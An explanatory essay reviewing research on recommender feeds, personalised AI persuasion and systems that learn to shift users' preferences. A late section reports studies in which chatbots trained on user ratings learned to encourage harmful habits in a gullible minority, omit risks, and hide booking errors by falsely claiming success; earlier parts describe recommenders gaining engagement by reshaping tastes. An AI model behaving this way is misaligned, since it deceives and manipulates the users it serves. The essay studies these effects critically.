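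Among people who saw this page without extra information, 73 per cent changed at least one of the outlets they followed. Across all versions of the page, the average political slant of the outlets people followed fell by 0.24 standard deviations, about half the gap between partisans and independents. The changes were still there four weeks later. Following an outlet through the page more than doubled the chance that someone would visit its website in the next month.

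People had apparently not chosen their old sources very carefully. Asked how they usually came to follow a news page, 72 per cent said someone had shared its content or Facebook had recommended it. People also described an ideal mix of news that was less slanted than what they followed. The average gap was 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, roughly the distance between MSNBC and the *New York Times*.

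### Why people ask for both

Stated preferences made feeds more one-sided on Twitter and less one-sided on Facebook, but the two studies used different survey questions, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. On Twitter, people judged one tweet at a time and couldn't say how many similar tweets they wanted. Someone might welcome each of ten agreeable tweets and still not want a feed of nothing else. The politics-and-sport example has the same problem, with predictions in place of survey answers.

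The studies also offered people different choices. Milli and colleagues note that civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce in the small pool they re-ranked, so conservatives who rejected a liberal's insult were not necessarily rejecting liberal news. In the Facebook study, the researchers offered a menu of reasonably reliable outlets. People rarely added others, so the menu clearly mattered. But Braghieri and colleagues found that people's own choices also mattered, because they tended to pick outlets that brought them closer to their stated ideal.

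Finally, a person can follow a new news outlet without dropping another, whereas adding a tweet to a list of ten means removing one. Suppose someone follows five outlets, each with a slant of 0.6, and adds one at 0 and one at −0.2. The average slant falls to 0.4, although the person still follows the original five. Facebook's ranking would then determine how often posts from the new outlets appeared.

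People may also have chosen moderate outlets to impress the researchers. To check, the team told a separate group that researchers could no longer see which pages they followed, and asked for permission to see them again only at the end. This group still moved towards more reliable outlets, though that is less direct evidence about slant.

A system that models people's preferences could make feeds narrower or broader. If it asks about items one by one and ranks by the answers, it will probably give people more of what they already agree with. A calibrated ranking can instead aim for the mix people want if the system asks them what that is.

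### Calibration, diversity targets and their costs

Calibration protects people's smaller interests, but it doesn't correct one-sided reading. Someone who gets 90 per cent of their political news from conservative sources would still get nine out of ten political items from those sources. The result also depends on which categories the system uses. If someone reads 60 per cent politics and 40 per cent sport, a list of six political items and four about sport would count as perfectly calibrated even if one party had written all six political items.

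A diversity target goes further by setting a minimum range of content, whatever the person's history. Ghasemian and colleagues tested a version of this by instructing their language models to broaden the range of topics and political views while keeping the list relevant, and to demote conspiratorial or extreme videos. The table shows the chance that a video of each kind ranked above one of any other kind.

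| | YouTube's order | Re-ranked to suit the viewer | With the added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the viewer's main topics | 51% | 57–61% | 54–55% |
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 48% | 50–62% | 24–43% |

The instructions made the lists somewhat less relevant, but the lists still matched viewers' interests at least as well as YouTube's did. The instructions also reversed most of the political narrowing that the language models had caused, but the lists were not significantly more diverse than YouTube's. The figures for extreme videos are approximate, because human judges agreed with only 62 per cent of the classifier's "conspiratorial or extreme" labels.

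A diversity target can also reduce how much people use a platform. The effect was small in the Facebook experiment, where people saw about 255 posts a day instead of 267 and spent about as much time on the site. A less careful mix could have a larger effect. In one of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, moderates given a conservative video and then mostly conservative suggestions watched for 4.9 minutes less than those with balanced suggestions. Liu and colleagues also cite research suggesting that opposing views can provoke a backlash, in which case showing people more of them might increase polarisation.

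Someone also has to decide what counts as diverse. If a company decides, the objection about paternalism applies again. Letting users set the mix avoids this, but few people ever adjust a control. The Facebook experiment suggests that many more would if a platform asked them to choose, although its participants were paid to take the surveys. Braghieri and colleagues propose that Facebook prompt people to review their news sources from time to time, as it already does with their privacy settings. Whoever wrote the list of suggested outlets would then have considerable influence over what people read.

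## Does knowing someone's psychology make it easier to steer them?

Anyone who chooses what people read has some influence over them, even without knowing anything about them. Critics of psychological profiles think that knowing someone's personality, values or fears adds a great deal to that influence. This is true only if a company can work out someone's psychology from the data it holds, and if that knowledge makes its messages work better on that person. The evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the second.

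### Working out what someone is like

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that Facebook likes can be used to predict personal traits such as politics and sexual orientation. Given two people's likes, their model could distinguish a Democrat from a Republican 85 per cent of the time and a gay man from a straight man 88 per cent of the time, although few of the gay men had liked anything explicitly about being gay.

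Personality is harder to infer. Psychologists usually describe it with five traits, the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In 2015, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell used likes to predict people's scores on a personality questionnaire. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.56, slightly better than the 0.49 for friends' predictions, but left more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

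Those models had to learn from many thousands of volunteers' likes, while a language model needs only a sample of the person's writing. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could estimate the Big Five personality traits from Facebook status updates with an average correlation of 0.29. This is much less accurate than the earlier models, but the language model needs no special training, so almost anyone could do it.

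A persuader needs slightly different knowledge, namely which argument will work on a particular person. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. Their system searches a person's old posts for anything relevant to the new topic, writes a short profile and predicts which replies will succeed. With one language model, the profile raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 33 to 47 per cent. The model improved much less on a measure that doesn't depend on its cutoff for predicting success. Given one reply that had changed the person's mind and one that hadn't, it would pick the right one 68 per cent of the time, up from 65 per cent.

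Personality scores seem to help even less. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice and measured how far their beliefs moved. In some conditions, they told GPT-4o to pursue a hidden aim, such as selling something. They then had four language models use each conversation to predict how far the person's beliefs had moved. Adding the person's demographics and Big Five scores raised the correlation between predicted and actual change from 0.38 to 0.42 for one model and made almost no difference to the other three.

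### Experiments in which matching helped

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting comes from a 2017 paper by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, who ran Facebook advertisements that reached about 3.5 million people. They used likes to find groups of people who were probably extraverted or introverted, or more or less open to new experiences, and wrote advertisements to suit each group. Advertisements that matched a group's personality got up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or general ones.

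However, Facebook's software decided who within each group saw which advertisement. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson replied that the people who saw matched and mismatched versions may therefore have differed in other ways, so the matching may not have caused the extra sales. Very few people who see an advertisement buy anything, so even 50 per cent more purchases means few extra buyers.

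Matz and a different team later had ChatGPT write the messages. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people found messages matched to their personality or politics more persuasive than unmatched ones, and matching also affected how much they were willing to pay or donate.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that matching political advertisements to people's personalities had a small but consistent benefit across four studies. It estimates that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would move an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of a scale of how persuasive they found the advertisement. That could matter in a close election if people who find an advertisement persuasive also change their minds, but they may not. Warning people about the targeting doesn't seem to remove the benefit. Matched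 advertisements were still more persuasive when Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings in the three studies reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. When the researchers gave GPT-4 basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing with it more were 81 per cent higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was smaller and could have been due to chance.

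This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it looks. The 81 per cent figure comes from comparing GPT-4 when it had the facts with people, so it includes whatever advantage GPT-4 has without them. The true figure could also be anywhere from 26 to 161 per cent. To learn what the facts added, we would have to compare GPT-4 with and without them, and the experiment was too small to measure that difference well.

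In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found language models and people about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. But only one comparison, from Salvi's debates, involved personalisation, so the meta-analysis also leaves open whether knowing someone's psychology makes them easier to steer.

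### What a profile adds to a good argument

The largest direct test is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

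The researchers gave the models personal information in three ways. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. In the second, the researchers trained models on earlier conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and political party. In the third, they trained a separate model to use all this information to choose which of at least a dozen possible replies was most likely to persuade that person.

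Without personalisation, the effect was 8.5 percentage points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a margin of error of 0.21. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any experiment, while other changes added much more.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Building a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 (estimate) |
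| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one written message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.50 |

Personalisation made the models about 5 per cent more persuasive, while the best further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent and the best instructions by 27 per cent. The models were most persuasive when they included many factual claims in their replies. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, so on this measure, knowing about the person had the same effect as adding one or two claims. The claims didn't have to be true. When told to rely on facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

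The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive.

Smaller experiments have found no benefit from personalisation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued with about 3,700 Americans over immigration or schools. Every approach moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and a message written for the individual did no better than a general one. But the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so their results are consistent with a benefit of 0.43 points.

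Language models also don't seem to need a psychological profile to persuade better than people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including several world champions. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its lead came mostly from supplying more information more quickly.

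### Why matching may add so little

Tailoring helps only if different messages work best on different people. The most it can add is

gain = (average effect when everyone gets their own best message) − (average effect of the best single message)

Suppose half of a population is cautious and half adventurous, and a campaign has two messages. The invented numbers below show how many points each message moves each group.

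| | Cautious | Adventurous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If people respond alike** | | | |
| Message A | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Message B | 8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Each group's best message | 9 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| **If people respond differently** | | | |
| Message A | 15 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Message B | 1 | 14 | 7.5 |
| Each group's best message | 15 | 14 | 14.5 |

Message A averages 8.5 points in both cases. Giving each person the message that suits them best would add only 0.4 points in the first case, where people respond alike, but 6 in the second. If the profile put only 70 per cent of people in the right group, those gains would fall to about 0.1 and 2.1 points. In the first case, the campaign would do better to send everyone message A if the profile were right less than about 56 per cent of the time.

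Tailoring messages to people's psychology helps a campaign only if different messages work best on different people. If message A works twice as well on the young as on the old but is still the best message for both, the campaign gains nothing by varying it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues checked whether 14 characteristics of the listener changed the AI's lead over human persuaders, and only two clearly did. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed and among those who knew less about the issue.

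*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested matching more directly. Each participant received a 200-word message that GPT-4 had written using their real characteristics, false ones or none. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved opinion.

| Issue | Right profile | Wrong profile | No profile |
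|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| All four | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On NATO, the message with no profile did better than both the message for the right profile and the one for the wrong profile. The message for the right profile did 4.66 points better than the one for the wrong profile, so an experiment with only those two groups would have looked like strong evidence for psychological targeting. Across all four issues, the difference between the right profile and no profile could be due to chance. Using more characteristics, up to nine, didn't significantly help.

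Charity appeals aimed at the wrong person also raised less than those matched to the reader in one experiment from *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026). The study showed people six short appeals and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals written for the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity raised no more than general ones. In the second, with 642 people, the personalised appeals each raised 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for general appeals and 11.0 per cent for appeals aimed at someone else.

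The language model's appeals were the same in both experiments, so the new result came from different human writers, different participants or chance. In the second experiment, readers rated the model's general and personalised appeals almost identically for persuasiveness (4.94 and 4.93 out of 7) and rated the wrongly personalised ones lower, at 4.55.

These results could arise because people respond to arguments in much the same way, which leaves little to gain from tailoring, or because language models are bad at tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may reduce groups to stereotypes, and Argyle and colleagues found that its personalised messages made much the same core arguments as its general ones. But the third method in the 2025 experiments learned from thousands of real conversations which replies worked, and it still added less than a point. This makes the first explanation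 more likely, at least for political arguments and simple profiles.

### Beyond a single political conversation

A company that has years of someone's messages knows far more than their age and political party. Akbulut and colleagues tested a richer profile in a study of 992 people, who talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model had a summary of a long survey covering personality, life events and hobbies. For another, it had access to the earlier conversations. For a third, it had no information about the participants.

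Personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the AI or, in a test of over-reliance, more willing to accept impossible suggestions. After the first day, people were less inclined to follow the personalised models' advice. This was true even in the memory group, whose model had nothing to remember yet, so the instruction to personalise probably put people off. But the models weren't meant to push anyone towards a particular choice, so the experiment tests trust more than steering.

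A profile can also include how someone is reacting in the moment. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In half the conversations, the headset passed their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot. Before people knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across all the conversations, having the signals moved people's opinions 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.07.

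These effects are large, but the sample was tiny, and the chatbot with the signals also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions and made more direct assertions, which may have been more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate would have shown whether the signals mattered.

The argument about uniform effects is also weaker outside politics. People may respond alike to a case for NATO, but their tastes in podcasts differ enormously, and personalised recommendations led Spotify users to play considerably more podcasts. A recommender steers people mostly by choosing what to show them, and matching that choice to the person can make it much more effective.

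A profile can also help a company choose whom to approach and when. A bank that doesn't tailor the wording of its advertisement for a high-interest loan still gains by showing it to people who are short of money this week. The persuasion experiments don't test this, because the researchers chose the moment and randomly assigned the messages.

Finally, a recommender can learn by trial what works on one person, without any theory of personality. For the viewer whose chance of watching a poker stream to the end rises from 5 to 40 per cent on lonely evenings, a rough calculation suggests that about ten lonely evenings and ten others would be enough to make the difference twice its standard error (a measure of chance variation). Rare decisions are much harder to learn from. If a remark about sore knees raises the chance of selling expensive shoes from 20 to 30 per cent, a shopping agent would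 need about 150 attempts with the remark and 150 without it. No one shops for shoes that often, so the agent would have to learn from other customers, which works only if they respond in similar ways.

A feed also records what people watch rather than what they believe, so it gets little direct feedback on whether it has changed someone's mind, while a chatbot can get more. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent designed to persuade the same person over several years of conversations. The agent records past sessions, the person's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked, and how the person makes concessions. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, notes that personalisation might work much better over months or years than in the brief exchanges Argyle and colleagues studied.

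### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would run for at least six months and randomly assign people to three versions of the same feed or assistant. The first would learn only what works on people in general. The second would build a detailed profile of each user and learn from that user's own reactions. The third would do the same but use a stranger's profile and reactions. All three would use the same items and language model, and their messages would be equally long and make about as many factual claims.

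Each system would try to move people towards a harmless goal chosen at random, such as supporting one charity over another or taking up one of two hobbies. Participants would agree beforehand to let the system try to influence them, but wouldn't know in which direction. The researchers would measure what people said and how they used their own money and time, then measure both again a month after the system stopped. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

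If messages based on people's own profiles influenced them more than both alternatives, and the gap widened over the months, the critics would be right that knowing someone makes them easier to steer. If messages based on a stranger's profile worked just as well, the effect would come from the style of personalised messages rather than from knowledge of the person.

If beliefs vary as much as they did in the study by Shen and colleagues, the test would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point advantage. To detect a 0.43-point advantage, it would need about 41,000 in each group.

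## Can a recommender learn to change preferences instead of serving them?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told a language model what to persuade people of. A recommender can change people without being told to. If a company trains a recommender to raise engagement over several months, the recommender can raise it either by finding things its users already like or by turning them into people who are easier to engage.

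A recommender could learn to change users' preferences without anyone intending it. Training keeps whatever patterns of recommendation earned more engagement, and some of them may have done so by changing what users prefer.

### Two items over ten sessions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most total reward, including reward that arrives many steps later. A recommender trained this way may show people something they like less today if it leads to more engagement later.

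Suppose a recommender shows a user one of two items in each session. The user clicks item A half the time, however often they see it. They click item B 30 per cent of the time at first, but each showing raises that chance by 20 percentage points, up to 90 per cent. The table gives the expected number of clicks from showing the same item every time.

| Sessions | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
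| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.8 |

A system that maximises clicks in the next session shows A, while one that maximises clicks over four or more sessions shows B, which the user clicks 90 per cent of the time by the fourth session. The system can do this without any concept of a preference, because it only has to learn from other users' records that people who have seen B a few times click it more.

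A user surveyed afterwards would probably say, sincerely, that B matched their interests, so this would look like a success. Ranking by survey answers instead of clicks doesn't remove the problem. If people also rate B more highly the more they see it, a system that maximises ratings over ten sessions will show B too. Deep preference modelling therefore has the same weakness as engagement-based ranking whenever a company keeps updating its model of what someone wants and rewards the system for satisfying the latest version.

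The numbers would be the same whether item B were opera, which some people come to love after a few evenings, or poker streams.

### Why short-sighted systems aren't always safe

An obvious remedy is to reward the system only for what happens next, which helps with some kinds of influence and not others. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A system that counts rewards over a longer period has time for influence that takes several steps and for that influence to yield more reward, as B does from the fourth session. The paper proves this for a simple class of cases in which a change in preferences is permanent. If the changed person yields more reward per step, on average, than the unchanged person ever could, a system with a long enough planning period will always cause the change.

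But a longer planning period can also reveal later losses, such as fewer visits from users who were shown clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

A short-sighted system can also change people's preferences by accident. Recommenders sometimes show items at random to find out who likes them. If the system in the example happened to show B twice, the user's chance of clicking it would rise to 70 per cent. The system would then show B every time, because B would now also be the better choice for the next session.

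It is also harder than it seems to build a system that stays short-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note that a system can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable. They call the incentive to change users "hidden" when the system does not learn to act on it. The incentive is usually hidden from a model that only predicts the next click, because its training never connects today's recommendation with the user's interests next month. But engineers can expose the system to this incentive by changing the training method, even if they keep the same objective.

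To test this, Krueger and colleagues had a learning program play a game against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point, so a program that maximises only the current round's score should never cooperate. Ordinary learning programs almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, because copies that had cooperated earlier scored well and were kept. Even without population-based training, a common method called Q-learning settled into cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five.

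The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where showing an article always raised readers' interest in similar ones. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the way articles changed readers' interests. Krueger and colleagues built this shift in interests into the simulation, so their result shows that a training method can enlarge such a shift, but not how common such shifts are.

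Real platforms also have a selection step, such as Instagram's automated search for ranking weights. The ranking model may predict only immediate reactions, but the search favours any weights that bring people back, even if they do so by strengthening a habit. This follows from how the search works, not from evidence of what has happened at Instagram.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program between copies of the environment so that the benefits of changing users go to whichever program comes next. This mostly worked in the game but failed in the simulated news service. The equivalent on a real platform would be to move users between versions of the recommender every day. This would have a serious drawback, because the company could no longer tell which version was slowly driving people away with clickbait.

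### Predicting and penalising a shift

A company could instead let the system plan ahead but penalise it for changing people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. These users expect future feeds to resemble recent ones and gradually adopt preferences that such feeds would satisfy, though their current preferences slow this change. For example, a user who keeps getting cooking videos would come to like them, because they would then enjoy more of what they expect to be shown.

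The researchers trained a model on records of what the simulated users had seen and chosen. The model used these records to estimate each user's preferences and predict how those preferences would change under a recommender no one had used yet. In principle, a company could make such predictions before launching a new system.

To decide whether a predicted change is worrying, the company needs a baseline. The ideal baseline would be how the person's preferences would develop if they could see and consider everything available. Since no one can observe that, Carroll and colleagues use how the person's preferences would develop with a feed of random items, and call this the "natural" shift.

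The penalty adds two scores to the engagement score that the system normally maximises. One measures how well the items a user chose would have suited that user's initial preferences, and the other measures how well they would have suited the preferences the user would have developed with the random feed. All three scores count equally. The table shows the average total per user.

| Score according to | Short-sighted system | Long-term system | Long-term system with penalty |
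|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but from items that would have had no value to users under their original preferences. It moved most users towards the same preferences, which made their choices easier to predict. The short-sighted system did this too, though less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift. It also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, to a little below even the short-sighted system's level, though Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight.

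These results came from a test in which the researchers knew the users' true preferences. A company would have to rely on the model's estimates, which ranked the systems in the right order but were too favourable. The unpenalised long-term system's estimated combined score was 8.91, but its true score was 6.33.

The simulation shows that the penalty can work, but the test favoured it. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term system would gain by shifting preferences, and they judged the penalised system by the same scores it had learned to maximise. They also note that real people's preferences are more complex and depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what they expect to see in their feeds.

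Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, look for a way to keep preferences where they are. They represent a person's taste, p, and an item, q, as arrows of length one. The person's liking for the item, written p·q, runs from −1, when the arrows point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point the same way. After the person sees the item, their new taste is

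p + η(p·q)q

shrunk or stretched back to length one, where η sets how easily exposure changes them. Taste therefore moves towards things the person likes and away from things they dislike. With η at 0.5, someone whose liking for an item starts at 0.5 would reach 0.79 after seeing it twice and 0.97 after five times.

In this model it is very easy to please people, because a system can keep showing them anything they mildly like and their tastes will drift towards it. If there are fewer items than people, tastes bunch together around the items, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". Always showing the item closest to someone's taste doesn't prevent this, since the person still drifts towards that item. A random mix can do better at limiting drift if the items' pulls balance. Someone whose taste lies midway between folk and jazz would become a jazz fan if they were shown only jazz,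 but their taste would stay roughly the same if they were shown an even mix of the two.

The method needs a suitable range of items, and it works only if people become less impressionable over time. It also has to estimate someone's original taste from their reactions to items that are already changing that taste. The model leaves out boredom, which makes people like an item less the more they see it. If boredom outweighed familiarity, item B would never make up for the sessions used on it, and a long-term system would gain nothing by showing it.

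People might also protect themselves by clicking less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who do this whenever their opinions have moved too far from where they began. In theory and in simulation, these users drift less than those who keep clicking at the same rate, although friends who go on clicking still influence them. They have to notice that they are changing, though. The model also assumes that someone who stops clicking is pulled back towards their original opinion, so it doesn't cover tastes that exposure has changed permanently.

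### Language models trained on users' approval

Chatbots raise the same problem when companies train them on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3, a small open model, to get a thumbs up from users simulated by other language models.

One of their set-ups closely resembles the two-item example. A simulated user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and asks the chatbot for advice. Users who go ahead enjoy it at first and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so many more users went ahead, and this change in the users raised its ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, since few people would have such a reliably good experience.

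In another set-up, users described a harmful habit they wanted to indulge. Nearly all of them rewarded sound advice, but 2 per cent gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged the habit. Background notes in the prompt described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged the habit in the 2 per cent and gave everyone else good advice. It also learned to target them when the notes distinguished them by something other than gullibility. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

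The fixes were unreliable. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's results on the standard tests but did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some cases. But a travel-booking chatbot that had learned to hide errors by claiming that bookings had gone through responded differently. With the harmful conversations removed, it learned to talk people out of booking, which the second model was less likely to catch.

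Most of this behaviour exploits weaknesses that people already have, so it is better evidence about manipulation than about preference shifts. Training for conversations of up to ten turns didn't make the chatbots noticeably worse, though Williams and colleagues think their training method was too unstable to find longer strategies. No real people took part, so the experiments can't show how many users give this kind of feedback. But they do show that a small minority could be enough, and that a system can use a background note, which is a simple profile, to choose whom to target.

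### The sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders cause undesirable preference shifts in practice. Real-world studies provide evidence that using apps can change people. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who used social media less for three weeks wanted it less afterwards. In another study, switching on X's ranked feed changed some political opinions. But neither study shows that a recommender learned to change users because the changed users engaged more.

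In a large field experiment, a real recommender learned from an unusual event, with lasting effects on how people used the service. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random 10 per cent of users, it raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one reminder.

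Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75 per cent more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 per cent more overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. The intervention was small, since only 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder and a typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

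The researchers think the recommender's own learning caused this, in four steps.

1. Before the campaign, the recommender rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them. Without showing them, it could not learn this.
2. The boost put a celebrity video in these people's feeds, and many of them responded to it.
3. The recommender treated the responses as new evidence about their tastes and changed what it showed them.
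4. The new feeds held their attention better, so they stayed longer, even after the boost had ended.

The changes in people's feeds support this account. Games, anime and sport took up a larger share than before, and books, cars and news a smaller one. The categories that gained most were generally those that fans of celebrity videos had been getting before the campaign. Use of the app's live streams, which the boosted ranking doesn't control, did not change.

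Luo and colleagues interpret this as the recommender discovering people's existing preferences. Their data can't rule out a preference shift, because they record what people saw and watched but include no separate measure of what people wanted before and after. People also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown in almost every category. Better matching would explain that, but so might a stronger habit of staying up with the app. Luo and colleagues argue that habit can't be the main cause, because it wouldn't explain why the content of the feeds changed. Habit could still have helped the effect last.

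Some details also fit the discovery account poorly. Over the following eight weeks, the share of celebrity videos in people's feeds rose by only 0.6 per cent of its previous level, while the share of games rose by 3.9 per cent. The account also predicts that the recommender would learn most about people who had been getting a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

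A platform could test whether a campaign of recommendations changed users' tastes or revealed existing ones by comparing users who received the campaign with users who didn't. It would offer both groups the same random selection of videos before and after the campaign. If the treated group's choices from that selection changed more than the other group's, their tastes had shifted. If their choices stayed the same and only their ordinary feeds differed, the recommender had discovered what they already liked.

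Discovery isn't necessarily good for people either, as the pantry stocked with Doritos shows. The experiment didn't measure whether users were glad to be watching gaming clips at 2 a.m., and the platform ran the campaign because it accepted that too much late-night use was bad for them.

### Which changes are illegitimate?

People's preferences would change even without a recommender, as they make friends, grow older or fall ill. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. It is hard to find a rule for telling them apart that an engineer could build into a system.

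One approach is to choose which version of the person judges the recommendations. In the two-item example, we can treat the user's chance of clicking an item as a measure of how much they value it. Item A then scores 5.0 over ten sessions whichever version judges it, but item B's score varies widely with the version.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Score for B | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
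| Those at the start | 3.0 | Holds people to what they once wanted, even if they have good reasons to change |
| Those at the time of each session | 7.8 | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Those at the end | 9.0 | Gives the person no say until after the system has changed them |
| Those the person would have had with a random feed | 6.6 | Treats random exposure as neutral |

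The last score assumes that the random feed is equally likely to show A or B. Such a feed shows B often enough to create the taste for B by itself, so the shift counts as acceptable under the "natural" baseline. But if the random feed drew from a million items, B would hardly ever appear and its score would stay close to 3.0. The evaluation of the same recommender would therefore depend on how many other items the platform carried.

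Judging a system by people's initial preferences doesn't always protect them from influence. A 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about someone whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into writing poetry. He would then hate it, but the assistant would keep encouraging him because he had originally wanted to be a poet.

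The paper compares eight such standards, including the four in the table. One counts only the next step, which still permits clickbait. Another lets the system do anything that leaves preferences on their natural course, but in most of the paper's examples this means doing nothing. A third relies on one privileged set of preferences, such as those the person would have after correcting their errors in reasoning, and someone has to decide what those preferences are.

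The most cautious standard, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, lets a system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In the two-item example, if the user would otherwise be watching A, this forbids showing B, because the person at the start would object. The standard would therefore block a harmful new taste, such as one for poker, but also a worthwhile one, such as one for opera. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight standards either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

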